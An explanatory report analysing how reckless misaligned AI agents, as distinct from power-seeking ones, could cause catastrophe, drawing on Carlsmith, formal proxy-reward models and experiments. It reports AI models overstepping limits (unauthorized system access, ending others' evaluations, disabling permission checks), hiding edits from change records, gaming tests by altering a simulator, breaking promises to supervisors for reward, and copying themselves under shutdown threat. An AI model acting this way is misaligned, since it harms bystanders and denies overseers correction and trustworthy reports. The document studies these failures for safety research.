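# Catastrophe from reckless misaligned AI agents that do not seek power

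## What is a reckless AI agent, and how does it differ from one that seeks power?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions in the world, such as running commands or moving money, to complete a task. An agent is misaligned when it does things its designers did not intend because something is wrong with its goals. Much of the writing on how misaligned AI could cause a disaster concerns agents that seek power, which gather resources or resist being switched off and, in the worst case, take control from humanity. A reckless agent could also cause a disaster, without pursuing control. It does serious damage while working towards the goal it was given, even though it could see the damage coming.

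### Four failures on one power grid

Take an invented case. A utility puts an AI agent in charge of a regional power grid and instructs it to minimize outages, which the utility measures as the minutes its own customers spend without electricity. The agent can open and close lines, buy power from neighboring grids and send out repair crews. A winter storm arrives and demand rises beyond what the lines can carry. The agent could fail in any of these ways:

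- It lacks a fact. Its map of the network is out of date, and it cuts a line that now feeds a hospital. With a correct map it would have cut a different line.
- It acts inconsistently. Faced with the same readings ten times, it would act sensibly nine times and once disconnect a whole district, for no reason that any goal explains.
- It knowingly accepts damage to others. It calculates that drawing heavily on the neighboring grid will keep its own customers supplied and leave the neighboring region dark for two freezing days. Outages there do not count in its score, so it goes ahead.
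- It secures itself against shutdown. It calculates that engineers will switch it off when they see what it is doing, and that its customers would then lose power, so it locks the engineers out of the control system.

This report covers only the agent that knowingly accepts damage to others. It stops if an engineer orders it to, but by then the neighboring region may already have lost power.

| What goes wrong | Does the agent foresee the harm? | Is its behavior consistent? | Does it pursue control? | Does it resist correction? |
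|---|---|---|---|---|
| It lacks a fact | No | Yes | No | No |
| It acts inconsistently | Sometimes | No | No | No |
| It accepts damage to others (reckless) | Yes, or it easily could | Yes | No | No |
| It secures itself (power-seeking) | Usually | Yes | Yes, as a means to its goal | Yes |

Real incidents can mix these failures. An agent with a poor map may also be careless about hospitals.

The grid example also illustrates some related terms. The utility's instruction is a misspecified goal, one that leaves out or distorts something its designers care about, in this case the neighbors. The error can be in the instruction itself or in what the agent learned during training. The count of customer minutes is a proxy reward, a measurable score that only approximates what people want. Relabeling outages as planned maintenance to remove them from the count would be reward hacking, which means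 getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The blackout next door is a side effect, a change the agent causes that is not part of its goal. Side effects can be harmless, and an agent that causes a harmful one is reckless only if it foresaw the harm, or could easily have foreseen it, and went ahead anyway.

### Misaligned behavior and ordinary error

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes misaligned behavior as unintended but still competent, which separates the first two failures from the last two. A system built to make money on the stock market might lose money because it misjudged a share price. Its designers did not intend the loss, but the loss is not misaligned behavior on this account, because the system was trying to do what they wanted. Carlsmith compares misalignment to a heat-seeking missile that pursues the wrong target, and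 contrasts this with a nuclear plant melting down. Similarly, an employee who steals from the company is a different problem from one who gives a bad presentation.

By this standard, the grid agent with the outdated map is mistaken, while the agent that draws its neighbors' power is misaligned. Google DeepMind makes a similar distinction between mistakes and misalignment. The erratic agent is not misaligned either, because no faulty goal explains its behavior. Researchers have begun to measure how much of a model's error is this kind of inconsistency.

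It can be hard to tell whether to blame a system's objectives or something else for a harm. Carlsmith admits to having no rigorous account of this distinction and doubts that it will always be deep. Suppose the grid agent could have checked its map in a second but did not, because its goal gave no weight to hospitals. It lacked a fact because of its goal, so it is reckless. The definition includes harm that an agent could easily foresee in order to cover such cases.

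Carlsmith also uses the example of a system that runs a power grid to distinguish harmful misalignment from the kind that threatens humanity's future. The designers want electricity to reach both town A and town B, but in certain storms the system sends it only to town A. This system is misaligned and may do a great deal of harm, but Carlsmith considers it much less dangerous than one that breaks into other computers to improve its calculations, or one that resists being removed from the grid.

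Carlsmith hypothesizes that a capable agent would not, by default, stop at reckless behavior. Power helps with almost any objective, so an agent that plans well, understands how power works and has a faulty objective should be expected to seek power too. This idea is usually called instrumental convergence. Carlsmith presents it as an empirical claim that could turn out false in particular systems. Developers might, for example, train a grid agent so strongly against visible attempts to gain power that it never considers seeking power but still neglects town B. Carlsmith suspects that this would be difficult, because the agent would have to keep passing over a useful option it could recognize. If that is right, purely reckless agents may be more common among systems with limited abilities or short tasks than among very capable long-term planners.

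### How developers use the word "reckless"

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most explicit descriptions of recklessness in its own systems. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, uses the word for cases where the model appears to ignore safety constraints that are either common sense or explicitly stated. In one case, a researcher asked an early version to end a single evaluation. The model ended all similar evaluations, including every other user's, despite specific warnings to be careful. It carried out a legitimate request but destroyed other people's work, which a more careful method would have spared.

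This definition describes the model's conduct. Anthropic notes that the term is loose and does not generally imply anything about the model's internal reasoning or how it weighed the risk. Anthropic went further in a September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. There it described recklessness as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. That is a claim about the model's dispositions, which requires more evidence than a record of what the model did.

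In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes still took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that analyses of the model's internal workings indicated it was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive. This is the best support so far for the idea that an AI system can knowingly accept damage. It doesn't quite show that the model foresaw harm, since a system may recognize that an action breaks a rule without predicting who will suffer from it.

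In the most serious of the four incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was working in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. If this reasoning reflected what it believed, the model did not foresee real harm. It easily could have, so the case counts as reckless under the definition used here.

### When using resources becomes seeking power

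Almost every task uses resources, so an agent that acquires money, passwords or computing power is not necessarily seeking power.

Carlsmith defines power-seeking broadly, as active efforts to gain or keep power in ways the designers did not intend, such as hacking or getting access to money or extra computing resources. An agent that did any of these things for the sake of one task would qualify. Carlsmith accepts that some power-seeking of this kind is not especially worrying. One example, borrowed from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, is a robot police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise remains open to human instruction.

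Control can also be useful within a single task even when nobody has rewarded it. Carlsmith cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight, but they learned to take the ramps and lock them in place before the seekers could use them. The hiders were keeping resources from their opponents in a game, which differs from keeping them from the people in charge.

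For comparing reckless agents with power-seeking ones, a later line is more useful. What sets a power-seeking agent apart, and makes it so hard to deal with, is that it works against the people trying to stop it. So an agent that takes credentials, money or computing power as a step in a task has begun to seek power when at least one of two things is true:

- the gain outlasts the task, because the agent keeps it for later use
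- the agent defends the gain against people who would take it back.

On the invented grid, an agent is reckless if it uses an administrator's password without permission to reroute one line and never uses the password again. If it stores a hidden copy of the password for the next storm, it is seeking power, even though its only goal is still to prevent outages. An agent that rents extra servers and forgets to return them after the task has caused a side effect, because it is not keeping them for any purpose.

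The Mythos 5 incident is a borderline case. During the exercise, the model needed a phone number, and to pay for one it tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency. This is power-seeking on Carlsmith's wide definition but reckless on the narrower one, because the model sought the money for a single purchase and turned to a free alternative when the attempt failed. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight in any of the four incidents.

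A newer model shows the same pattern with permissions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports rare cases in which the model worked around safeguards, and very rare ones in which it started subordinate agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that they served the user's task. An agent that removes a check for one job has taken a freedom it should not have, but it has not yet tried to keep that freedom.

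Concealment is harder to classify. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, Anthropic found early versions of Mythos Preview taking actions that they appeared to recognize as forbidden and then trying to hide them. One version edited files without permission and made sure the edits would not show up in the record of changes. The company was fairly confident that this too was an attempt to finish the task, with no hidden goal behind it. But people cannot correct damage they do not know about, so an agent that hides its work is to that extent protecting it from correction. A single cover-up of a shortcut is a borderline case, but an agent that routinely hid what it had done would be resisting correction, whatever its goal, and would no longer fit the reckless row of the table.

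These are mostly a developer's judgments about its own models, and inferring a system's goals from its behavior is uncertain. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an evaluation group, for an independent investigation of the four incidents.

### What counts as a catastrophe

None of the incidents above was a catastrophe, which here means harm on the scale of dozens of deaths or a billion dollars, or more. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, uses a similar threshold of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property losses (the text is in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)). New York's RAISE Act first set its threshold at 100 people and then adopted California's figures, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*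 (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version in March 2026 and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The California law does not cover every accident of that size. Its definition of catastrophic risk applies only when the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
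- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The reckless grid agent might do nothing on SB 53's list of conduct. Hundreds of people nearby could freeze to death while it operated equipment it was permitted to operate, watched by engineers who could have stopped it. The list omits manslaughter and the destruction of property, which are probably the closest human equivalents. A separate part of the law requires developers to report any loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. This might cover some reckless accidents, but the law does not define "loss of control". The figures in SB 53 are therefore useful for measuring the size of an accident, but its list of conduct is too narrow to cover the accidents discussed here.

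An existential catastrophe is far worse, because it permanently destroys humanity's prospects. In Carlsmith's argument, even the "high-impact" power-seeking that precedes existential catastrophe causes more than $1 trillion of damage in total, a thousand times the Californian threshold. Arguments for how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe tend to depend on systems that gather influence. *Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey of such arguments, finds this element in the accounts of Carlsmith, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Richard Ngo.

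Carlsmith concentrates on power-seeking because ordinary technological damage is passive. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or to defeat the people cleaning it up. A reckless agent is active while it works on its task, but the damage it leaves behind is passive too. People can begin repairs as soon as they notice the damage and stop the agent. To cause an existential catastrophe by itself, such an agent would have to do something irreversible on an enormous scale before anyone intervened.

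## How does a wrongly specified goal lead a capable agent to cause damage?

A misspecified goal can cause damage through what it omits. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over whenever that is the quickest way.

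The designers could deduct reward for a broken vase, but they can't list in advance everything else the robot might do, such as short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. An agent whose goal covers only one aspect of a large environment is in effect indifferent to the rest, so it may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage in its task. Amodei and colleagues also expect side effects to be harmful on average, because people have already arranged much of their environment to suit themselves, and an arbitrary change is more likely to make it worse than better.

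The vase example shows why an agent would accept damage. Later researchers have built mathematical models to work out how bad the damage could get.

### Trading away what the goal omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied a person who hands a task to an agent but can describe only part of what matters. Their model assumes that:

- the person values several things and always prefers more of each
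- resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one thing means less of another
- the proxy reward counts only some of the things
- the agent pushes its score as high as the world allows, and nobody changes the goal in the meantime.

Suppose there are 100 units of a resource, such as money or staff time, to divide among four things people value. The value of each thing is the square root of the units it receives, so the first few units add the most value. An even split gives the highest possible total, 4 × √25 = 20. An agent scored on only two of the four things would give those two 50 units each and the others nothing, which reduces the total to 2 × √50, or about 14.1.

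| Units for each scored thing | Units for each omitted thing | Agent's score (square roots) | True value (square roots) | True value (logarithms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 12.9 |
| 40 | 10 | 12.6 | 19.0 | 12.0 |
| 49 | 1 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 |
| 49.99 | 0.01 | 14.1 | 14.3 | −1.4 |
| 50 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | falls without limit |

The agent does most of the damage near the end. Taking the first 15 units from each thing its goal omits lowers true value by about 1 point. Taking the last unit from each lowers it by almost 2 points and raises the agent's score by only 0.14.

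The loss also depends on how badly people need the omitted things. With square roots, the loss is limited because something that disappears adds zero to the true value. With logarithms, which might suit a necessity such as drinking water, the loss has no limit, and the true value drops by another 9.2 each time the omitted shares shrink by a factor of 100.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. If the agent's changes to the world eventually settle down, everything the goal omits ends at its lowest possible level. The true value can fall below any given level if extreme changes to the world are either impossible or bad on balance, which diminishing returns tend to ensure, and if at least one omitted thing can fall far enough. The result does not depend on how the agent optimizes.

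Such an agent can be useful for a while. If the scored things start with 10 units each and the omitted ones with 40, the true value rises from 19.0 to 20 as the agent evens out the shares, then falls to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a similar rise and fall in a simulated content recommender. Its designers cared about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but rewarded only revenue and engagement. A company that tested the system briefly might have seen only improvement.

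People can avoid the fall by changing the goal in time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an agent keeps making things better if its owner scores it on the things where a little more would currently help most, and regularly revises the list. This works only if the agent wastes nothing, does not hinder the revisions, and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. A reckless agent accepts correction, so it does not hinder revisions, but it may well act too fast. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an agent that leaves everything its goal omits exactly as it was, which is the idea behind impact penalties.

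### When the goal covers everything but gets something wrong

This model covers only goals that entirely omit something people value. A goal can also take account of everything people value, but in a simplified form. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) attributes this objection to a 2026 review by Neth and extends the analysis to such goals.

In one example, an agent controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the setting valued at 0 causes a crash. The agent assigns the same values to the first three settings but values the crash at 1.0, so it chooses the crash.

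Cross and colleagues prove that in a finite world where people consider no state perfect, an error about a single state can lead an agent to the worst outcome. A world of twenty on-off switches has over a million states, so such an agent could pass a test that tolerated one error in a million. If people consider many states perfect, the designers can tolerate more errors. The proof shows only that a disastrous set of values could pass the test, and it does not estimate how often training would produce one. Developers would also presumably check for disasters such as train crashes first.

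### How much would the designer have to spell out?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, asked how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to keep it safe. In their model, the designer has a true reward, which gives every possible outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent does not know the true reward. It receives a proxy reward, learns how its environment works, and picks the plan with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards are consequentialist, meaning they depend on outcomes and not on the actions that led to them, so the model does not cover a reward for imitating human actions.

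Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing the agent with two baselines:

- **Uninformed behavior.** A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network knows nothing about its surroundings or what anyone wants. It falls over and lies there. The "contemporary value" is the best expected true reward from behavior like this, which leaves the world roughly as it was before AI.
- **An uninformed goal.** The same robot is now superintelligent, but it maximizes an arbitrary score, such as the output of an untrained network that looks at its camera images. It might rearrange the whole world to produce high-scoring images. Marklund and colleagues have in mind cases where the result is worth close to zero to people, far below the contemporary value.

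The safety threshold lies somewhere between these baselines, and performance below it counts as catastrophic. This standard is relative and is not based on a number of deaths or dollars.

Their main theorem gives the least information about the true reward, in bits, that the proxy must contain for the agent to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ D ÷ p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, for whichever outcome is easiest to reach. D measures how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. If T is the threshold and q is a little above the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal, then

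D = T log₂(T/q) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − q))

D grows as q approaches zero. The division by p reflects the need for fallbacks. A designer might describe a safe outcome that is impossible in the agent's actual environment, so the agent needs a second one to aim for, and perhaps a third, up to roughly 1/p outcomes in total.

The amount of information the designer must supply depends heavily on T, q and p. With T at 0.5, q at 0.001 and p at one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the designer must supply about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues expect the designer to need far more in practice. For a coding agent, an outcome is a whole history of requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of them.

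That estimate is probably too high. D counts only the bits needed to single out a safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to describe it in full. If one history in a thousand were safe, about ten bits would be enough. The safe fraction could be tiny, since most random histories would make no sense, but nobody has measured it.

The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, so a designer could not rule out a billion bad histories at once by saying "avoid blackouts". It assumes, too, that what people value is independent of what the agent can bring about. Marklund and colleagues offer a second version in which outcomes come in groups of equal value. They argue that the designer must still specify an enormous amount if all the outcomes in a group are possible or impossible together. That condition seems doubtful for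 broad groups. "Every home has power tonight" covers a vast number of histories, and a competent agent could nearly always reach one of them. The theorem is therefore strong for an agent that cannot generalize about human values, but much weaker for one that can.

### Why competence makes the damage worse

Random behavior is safe in this model because an agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot steer it towards an extreme outcome, good or bad.

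Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that maintains the software for a utility's energy grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes regular simulation tests. If the agent does nothing, the utility keeps its existing grid. If it acts at random, it will struggle to write a change that the utility's engineers accept. A highly competent agent is more dangerous. It works out that most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so it loosens the limits and changes the simulator to keep passing the tests. Outages fall, but the grid has lost much of its protection and is at serious risk of a huge blackout.

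The utility could forbid this trick after discovering it. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually fix any single failure, but think there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance.

But random behavior is harmless only where people have kept dangerous controls out of easy reach. In a different context, Amodei and colleagues imagine an agent with a button that cuts power to a million homes. Pressing it takes no skill, so an agent acting at random could do it. A utility would create this danger by giving an agent direct access to its switches.

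### The right amount of capability

If harm comes from ability, limiting the agent's ability should reduce it. Marklund and colleagues prove that the right limit can also make the agent useful, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts from the best uninformed plans, which are harmless. It may then favor plans with a higher proxy reward, but it incurs a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The agent stays useless if there is no pressure to raise the proxy reward, and becomes the dangerous optimizer of the main theorem if the pressure is unlimited. At some level in between, it does better than the contemporary value, even if the proxy contains very little information, because weak pressure is enough to favor the better plans among a harmless set. In the example with 100 units, this would be like stopping when the shares are even.

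The proof requires that some of the harmless plans really are better than others. It shows that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist, but not how to find them or whether the gain would be worthwhile.

AI developers already do something similar when they penalize a model during training for moving too far from its original version. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found that this works when very large errors in the reward are extremely rare. When large errors are more common (a "heavy tail"), a model can earn an enormous reward while doing no more good than the original. The reward models they measured seemed to have light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward may not. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a worse case, in which the error has a much heavier tail than the true goal and further optimization becomes harmful.

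### Do language models pursue fixed goals?

All of this concerns agents that maximize a fixed score. Marklund and colleagues claim that their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces. But they concede that developers usually stop training before deployment and that the deployed models don't explicitly optimize such an objective, though the models might still behave as if they did.

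There is evidence that language models often do not pursue goals consistently. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most of the models it tested were not fully goal-directed. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues argue that language models are not optimizers by default and have to learn to act like optimizers. They gave models the same tasks many times and measured error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between attempts rather than from a consistent wrong answer. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, across science questions, coding tasks and safety questions. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but often not on hard ones.

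Hägele and colleagues also trained models to imitate a simple optimizer step by step. As the models grew, they learned the right target faster than they learned to move towards it consistently. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

These results are weaker evidence about misspecified goals, because Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers and believe the goals of those tasks contained no meaningful misspecification. They worry that when a goal is badly specified, errors from the goal itself would come to dominate as models improve. The main models they tested also date from 2025.

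Other evidence suggests that training can push models towards a proxy. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training, before any safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other described the reverse. They then gave the models a task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when trained to believe that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when trained to believe that it rewarded honesty. The gap was smaller for an earlier version, which broke the promise 40% and 24% of the time.

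So further training made the model more responsive to what it believed would score well. This still falls short of a fixed goal about the world. Højmark and colleagues stress that a model may behave this way on coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation, and its behavior changes with its beliefs about the grader.

The evidence on side effects in particular is less clear. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put language models into small grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. On several tasks the models scored much better on reward than on safety, and training smaller models on the reward widened the gap. The gap was smaller on the side-effects task, in which an agent can get a box stuck by pushing it into a corner. GPT-5-mini scored 41 on reward and 35 on safety, out of about 45. Çağatan and Zhao did not train models on this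 task. They also told the models nothing about the purpose of the tasks, so some failures were simply misunderstandings.

In more realistic settings, agents usually avoid unrelated changes even without a complete list of what to leave alone. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs. For example, an agent might reply to a customer as asked but also comment on an internal ticket. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included unauthorized changes, and this fell to 4.1% when the researchers excluded tasks with ambiguous instructions. An agent indifferent to everything outside its instructions would probably have done worse. Language models seem to use what they have learned about people to fill in much of what an instruction omits.

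Unauthorized changes also did not simply rise with competence. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both completed about 88% of the tasks, but DeepSeek made unauthorized changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. The test recorded whether an action was authorized, not how much harm it did, and Marklund and colleagues are concerned with much more capable systems. Still, the result suggests that how developers train a model can matter as much as how capable it is. The theoretical models from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and from Marklund and colleagues apply best where developers train agents hard on a narrow score, and least where an agent draws on a broad sense of what people want.

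### Does the damage depend on seeking power?

Neither model assumes that the agent seeks power. In the 100-unit example, people have already given the agent control of the whole resource, and it does the damage by moving units within its authority. The grid agent can also loosen the safety limits within its authority. Changing the simulator is closer to power-seeking, because it disables a check that might have led engineers to step in.

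But neither model rules out power-seeking. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't specify how the agent raises its score. Marklund and colleagues connect plans directly to outcomes, and the plan with the highest proxy reward could involve locking out the engineers. Because neither model specifies how the agent causes harm, neither result is evidence that recklessness alone would be enough for a catastrophe.

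The results need some adjustment for a purely reckless agent, because people can stop it once they notice the damage. But in the logarithmic example the worst losses come at the end, so people might not notice until late. A utility company that checked its agent once a week might find no harm at one check and ruinous damage at the next.

The potential damage also depends on the agent's reach. Under the theorem of Marklund and colleagues, a designer must supply the most information when an arbitrary goal would lead to a nearly worthless world. An agent that can change only one utility's software could not make the world worthless, even with an arbitrary goal, so its designer would need to supply less information to keep it safe. The most extreme results require an agent that can reshape almost everything, and Carlsmith would expect an agent that capable to seek power as well. A smaller disaster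 requires much less reach, and people may give the agent that reach themselves, as the utility does with its grid.

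## When would an agent use up resources without limit?

An agent's ordinary use of materials, money or computing power becomes dangerous when nothing in its goal gives it a reason to stop.

### The paperclip maximizer

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in the goals of a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Its top goal turns out to be making paperclips, so it converts first the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

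An agent that values each additional paperclip as much as the last will always want more. Its goal alone doesn't explain how it could succeed, since people would try to stop it. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence could quite possibly defeat any such attempt, and that one with this goal "would resist with all its might any attempt to alter" the goal. So the original paperclip maximizer seeks power. A reckless version would want just as many paperclips but would stop when ordered to, and the damage would depend on how much it had already turned into paperclips.

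In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the general problem infrastructure profusion. EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* defines it as turning large parts of the accessible universe into infrastructure for some goal, at the expense of humanity's long-term potential. In another of Bostrom's examples, the "Riemann hypothesis catastrophe", an agent's only goal is to settle a famous conjecture about prime numbers. In the version in *Instrumental convergence*, an archived encyclopedia article, the agent tries to turn the whole earth into one giant computer.

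The argument is simplest for a task that has no end, such as calculating the digits of pi, because more computers can always produce more digits. Proving a conjecture is a task that can be finished, but an agent that already had a proof could keep using resources to make sure it contained no mistakes.

### Why asking for a fixed number may not help

Bostrom argued that asking for a fixed number of paperclips might not stop an agent from using up resources without limit. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) describes an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million. It makes them, but it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it keeps checking and eventually converts the solar system into equipment for counting paperclips. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, applies the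 same reasoning to an agent that wants only ten.

Suppose the agent has finished and has a 1% doubt about whether it really made a million. One unit of resources, perhaps a day's use of a data center, pays for a check that halves the remaining doubt. After n units, the doubt is

1% × (½)ⁿ

The remaining chance that the agent has fallen short is 0.5% after one unit of resources spent on checking, about 0.001% after ten and about one in 100 million after twenty. It never reaches zero. If the agent cares only about having made a million paperclips, another check always raises its expected score, so it has no reason to stop, even though all the checks together can never add more than the original 1%.

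*A Little Puzzle about Termination* quotes a condition Bostrom attached to this argument, that the agent keeps testing only "so long as there were no alternative action with a higher expected utility". An action's expected utility is the total value of its possible results, each weighted by how likely it is. An agent would therefore check endlessly only if it had no other use for its resources and lost nothing by using them up.

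### Prices, budgets and thresholds

The agent eventually stops checking if there is a penalty for using resources. Suppose each unit it uses subtracts a small share of the value it places on success. It will then use another unit on a check only if the check is worth more than the penalty. The table gives the number of units it would use at several penalty sizes. The last column is for less effective checks, which reduce the agent's doubt to a half, then a third, then a quarter of its original size.

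| Price of one unit, as a share of the value of success | Units the agent buys if each check halves the doubt | Units the agent buys if checks are less effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 6 | 9 |
| 1 in a million | 13 | 99 |
| 1 in a billion | 23 | 3,161 |
| Nothing | No limit | No limit |

The size of the penalty for using resources matters mainly when checks work poorly, because a penalty that is too low then allows a great deal of waste.

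A price on resources works here because each check is worth less than the one before. It would not stop the original paperclip maximizer if the agent gained one point for every paperclip and lost half a point for the resources used to make it. A price can also leave out what other people lose. The grid agent in the first section might pay the market rate for its neighbors' electricity, but that rate would not include the harm from two freezing days without power. An agent that takes resources without permission may pay nothing for them.

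A budget is simpler, because an agent limited to ten units stops at ten, whatever it values. But it still has a reason to use all ten, even though the tenth check removes only about 0.001 percentage points of doubt. The budget also limits only what somebody thought to count. A cap on an agent's own computing time may not include the programs it starts or the other agents it puts to work.

The programmers could also tell the agent to stop once it is 99.9% sure, which would take four checks in this example. People often settle for a result that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* objects that a machine could never be fully certain that it was 99.9% certain. This matters if the agent's goal is for the estimate to be correct, because the agent can then doubt the estimate and start checking again. An agent told to stop when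 its own estimate reaches 99.9% can read the number and stop.

Another weakness of a threshold is that it does not specify how the agent should reach it. A plan that uses a thousand data centers meets the threshold just as well as a plan that uses one, so the agent also needs a reason to prefer the plan that uses fewer resources.

*Superintelligence 12* suggests goals that take few resources to fulfill and short time horizons, which make building infrastructure less worthwhile. An agent that must have the paperclips ready by six o'clock gains nothing by checking them at seven, though it might still use far too many resources before six. Telling it to deliver "as soon as possible" doesn't set this kind of deadline, because it could keep checking after it delivers.

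### Do language models behave like this?

All of this assumes an agent that weighs every option by a single score. An essay in AI Frontiers argues that large language models do not appear to be maximizers of any kind. They learned mostly by imitating human text, and people do not keep at one task forever. The essay adds that this could change, because developers now also train models on problems that a computer can grade automatically, which rewards correct answers rather than resemblance to people. The o3 experiments in the previous section give this worry some support, since further training made a model more responsive to its grader.

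Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models can keep quantities in balance. They ran each of two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, ten times on each of four tasks. Each run lasted 100 steps. At each step the model received the current levels and the rewards for its last action, and responded with an amount to consume or harvest.

Both models did well when they had to keep one quantity near a target. They did worse with two independent quantities, and sometimes drove one of them far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini acted sensibly at first but later raised its consumption of one resource by 5 units at almost every step. It finished 10,978 units above a target of 100. Under the scoring rules, its consumption on step 99 earned 325 points, while the penalty for the excess was almost 110,000 points.

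In another task, the models could harvest up to ten units per step and divide them between two stocks. Rewards shrank as each stock grew, and the models lost points if the stocks were unbalanced. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku eventually put all ten units into the same stock at every step, ending with 1,076 units in one and 154 in the other. The last harvest earned it less than 1 point, while the penalty for imbalance was 460 points. A hint about the value of balance improved the results but did not prevent every failure.

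The remaining task involved a resource that grew back more slowly if the model took too much. GPT-4o mini took too little. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much, though Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta note in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that it did not use up the resource completely.

A competent maximizer would have stopped in these runs because the excess was ruining its score, even though the behavior looks like runaway maximizing. Pihlakas and Kuriakose designed the tasks so that the best-scoring action was also the desired one. They suggest several explanations, including that models copy their own recent actions or fall back on maximizing when they are uncertain. Copying seems to better fit the run that ended at 10,978, where the model's answers included the sequence 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, but the experiment cannot establish which explanation is correct.

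BioBlue shows that learning from human text did not reliably teach these two models when to stop. We can't infer from it how common the problem is, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose gave no overall failure rate and both models are now far behind the best ones.

Models have also exhausted shared resources. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), groups of simulated fishers drew on one stock of fish for up to 12 months. Seven open-weight models from the Llama and Mistral families all destroyed the fishery in the first month, for a total gain of 20 out of a possible 120. People have this problem too, because fishers who each want only a moderate catch can still empty a lake together.

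An explicit limit can help, but it may weaken under pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes tests in which researchers told agents not to consume or interfere with any of a computer cluster's resources. Under this rule, one agent's rate of "over-scaling", or excessive expansion, was 0%, though it still copied itself in 20% of runs. When the researchers added that failure would lead to shutdown and replacement, its over-scaling rate rose to 20% and its copying rate to 30%. Another agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not copy itself in either condition.

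### Loops that nobody ends

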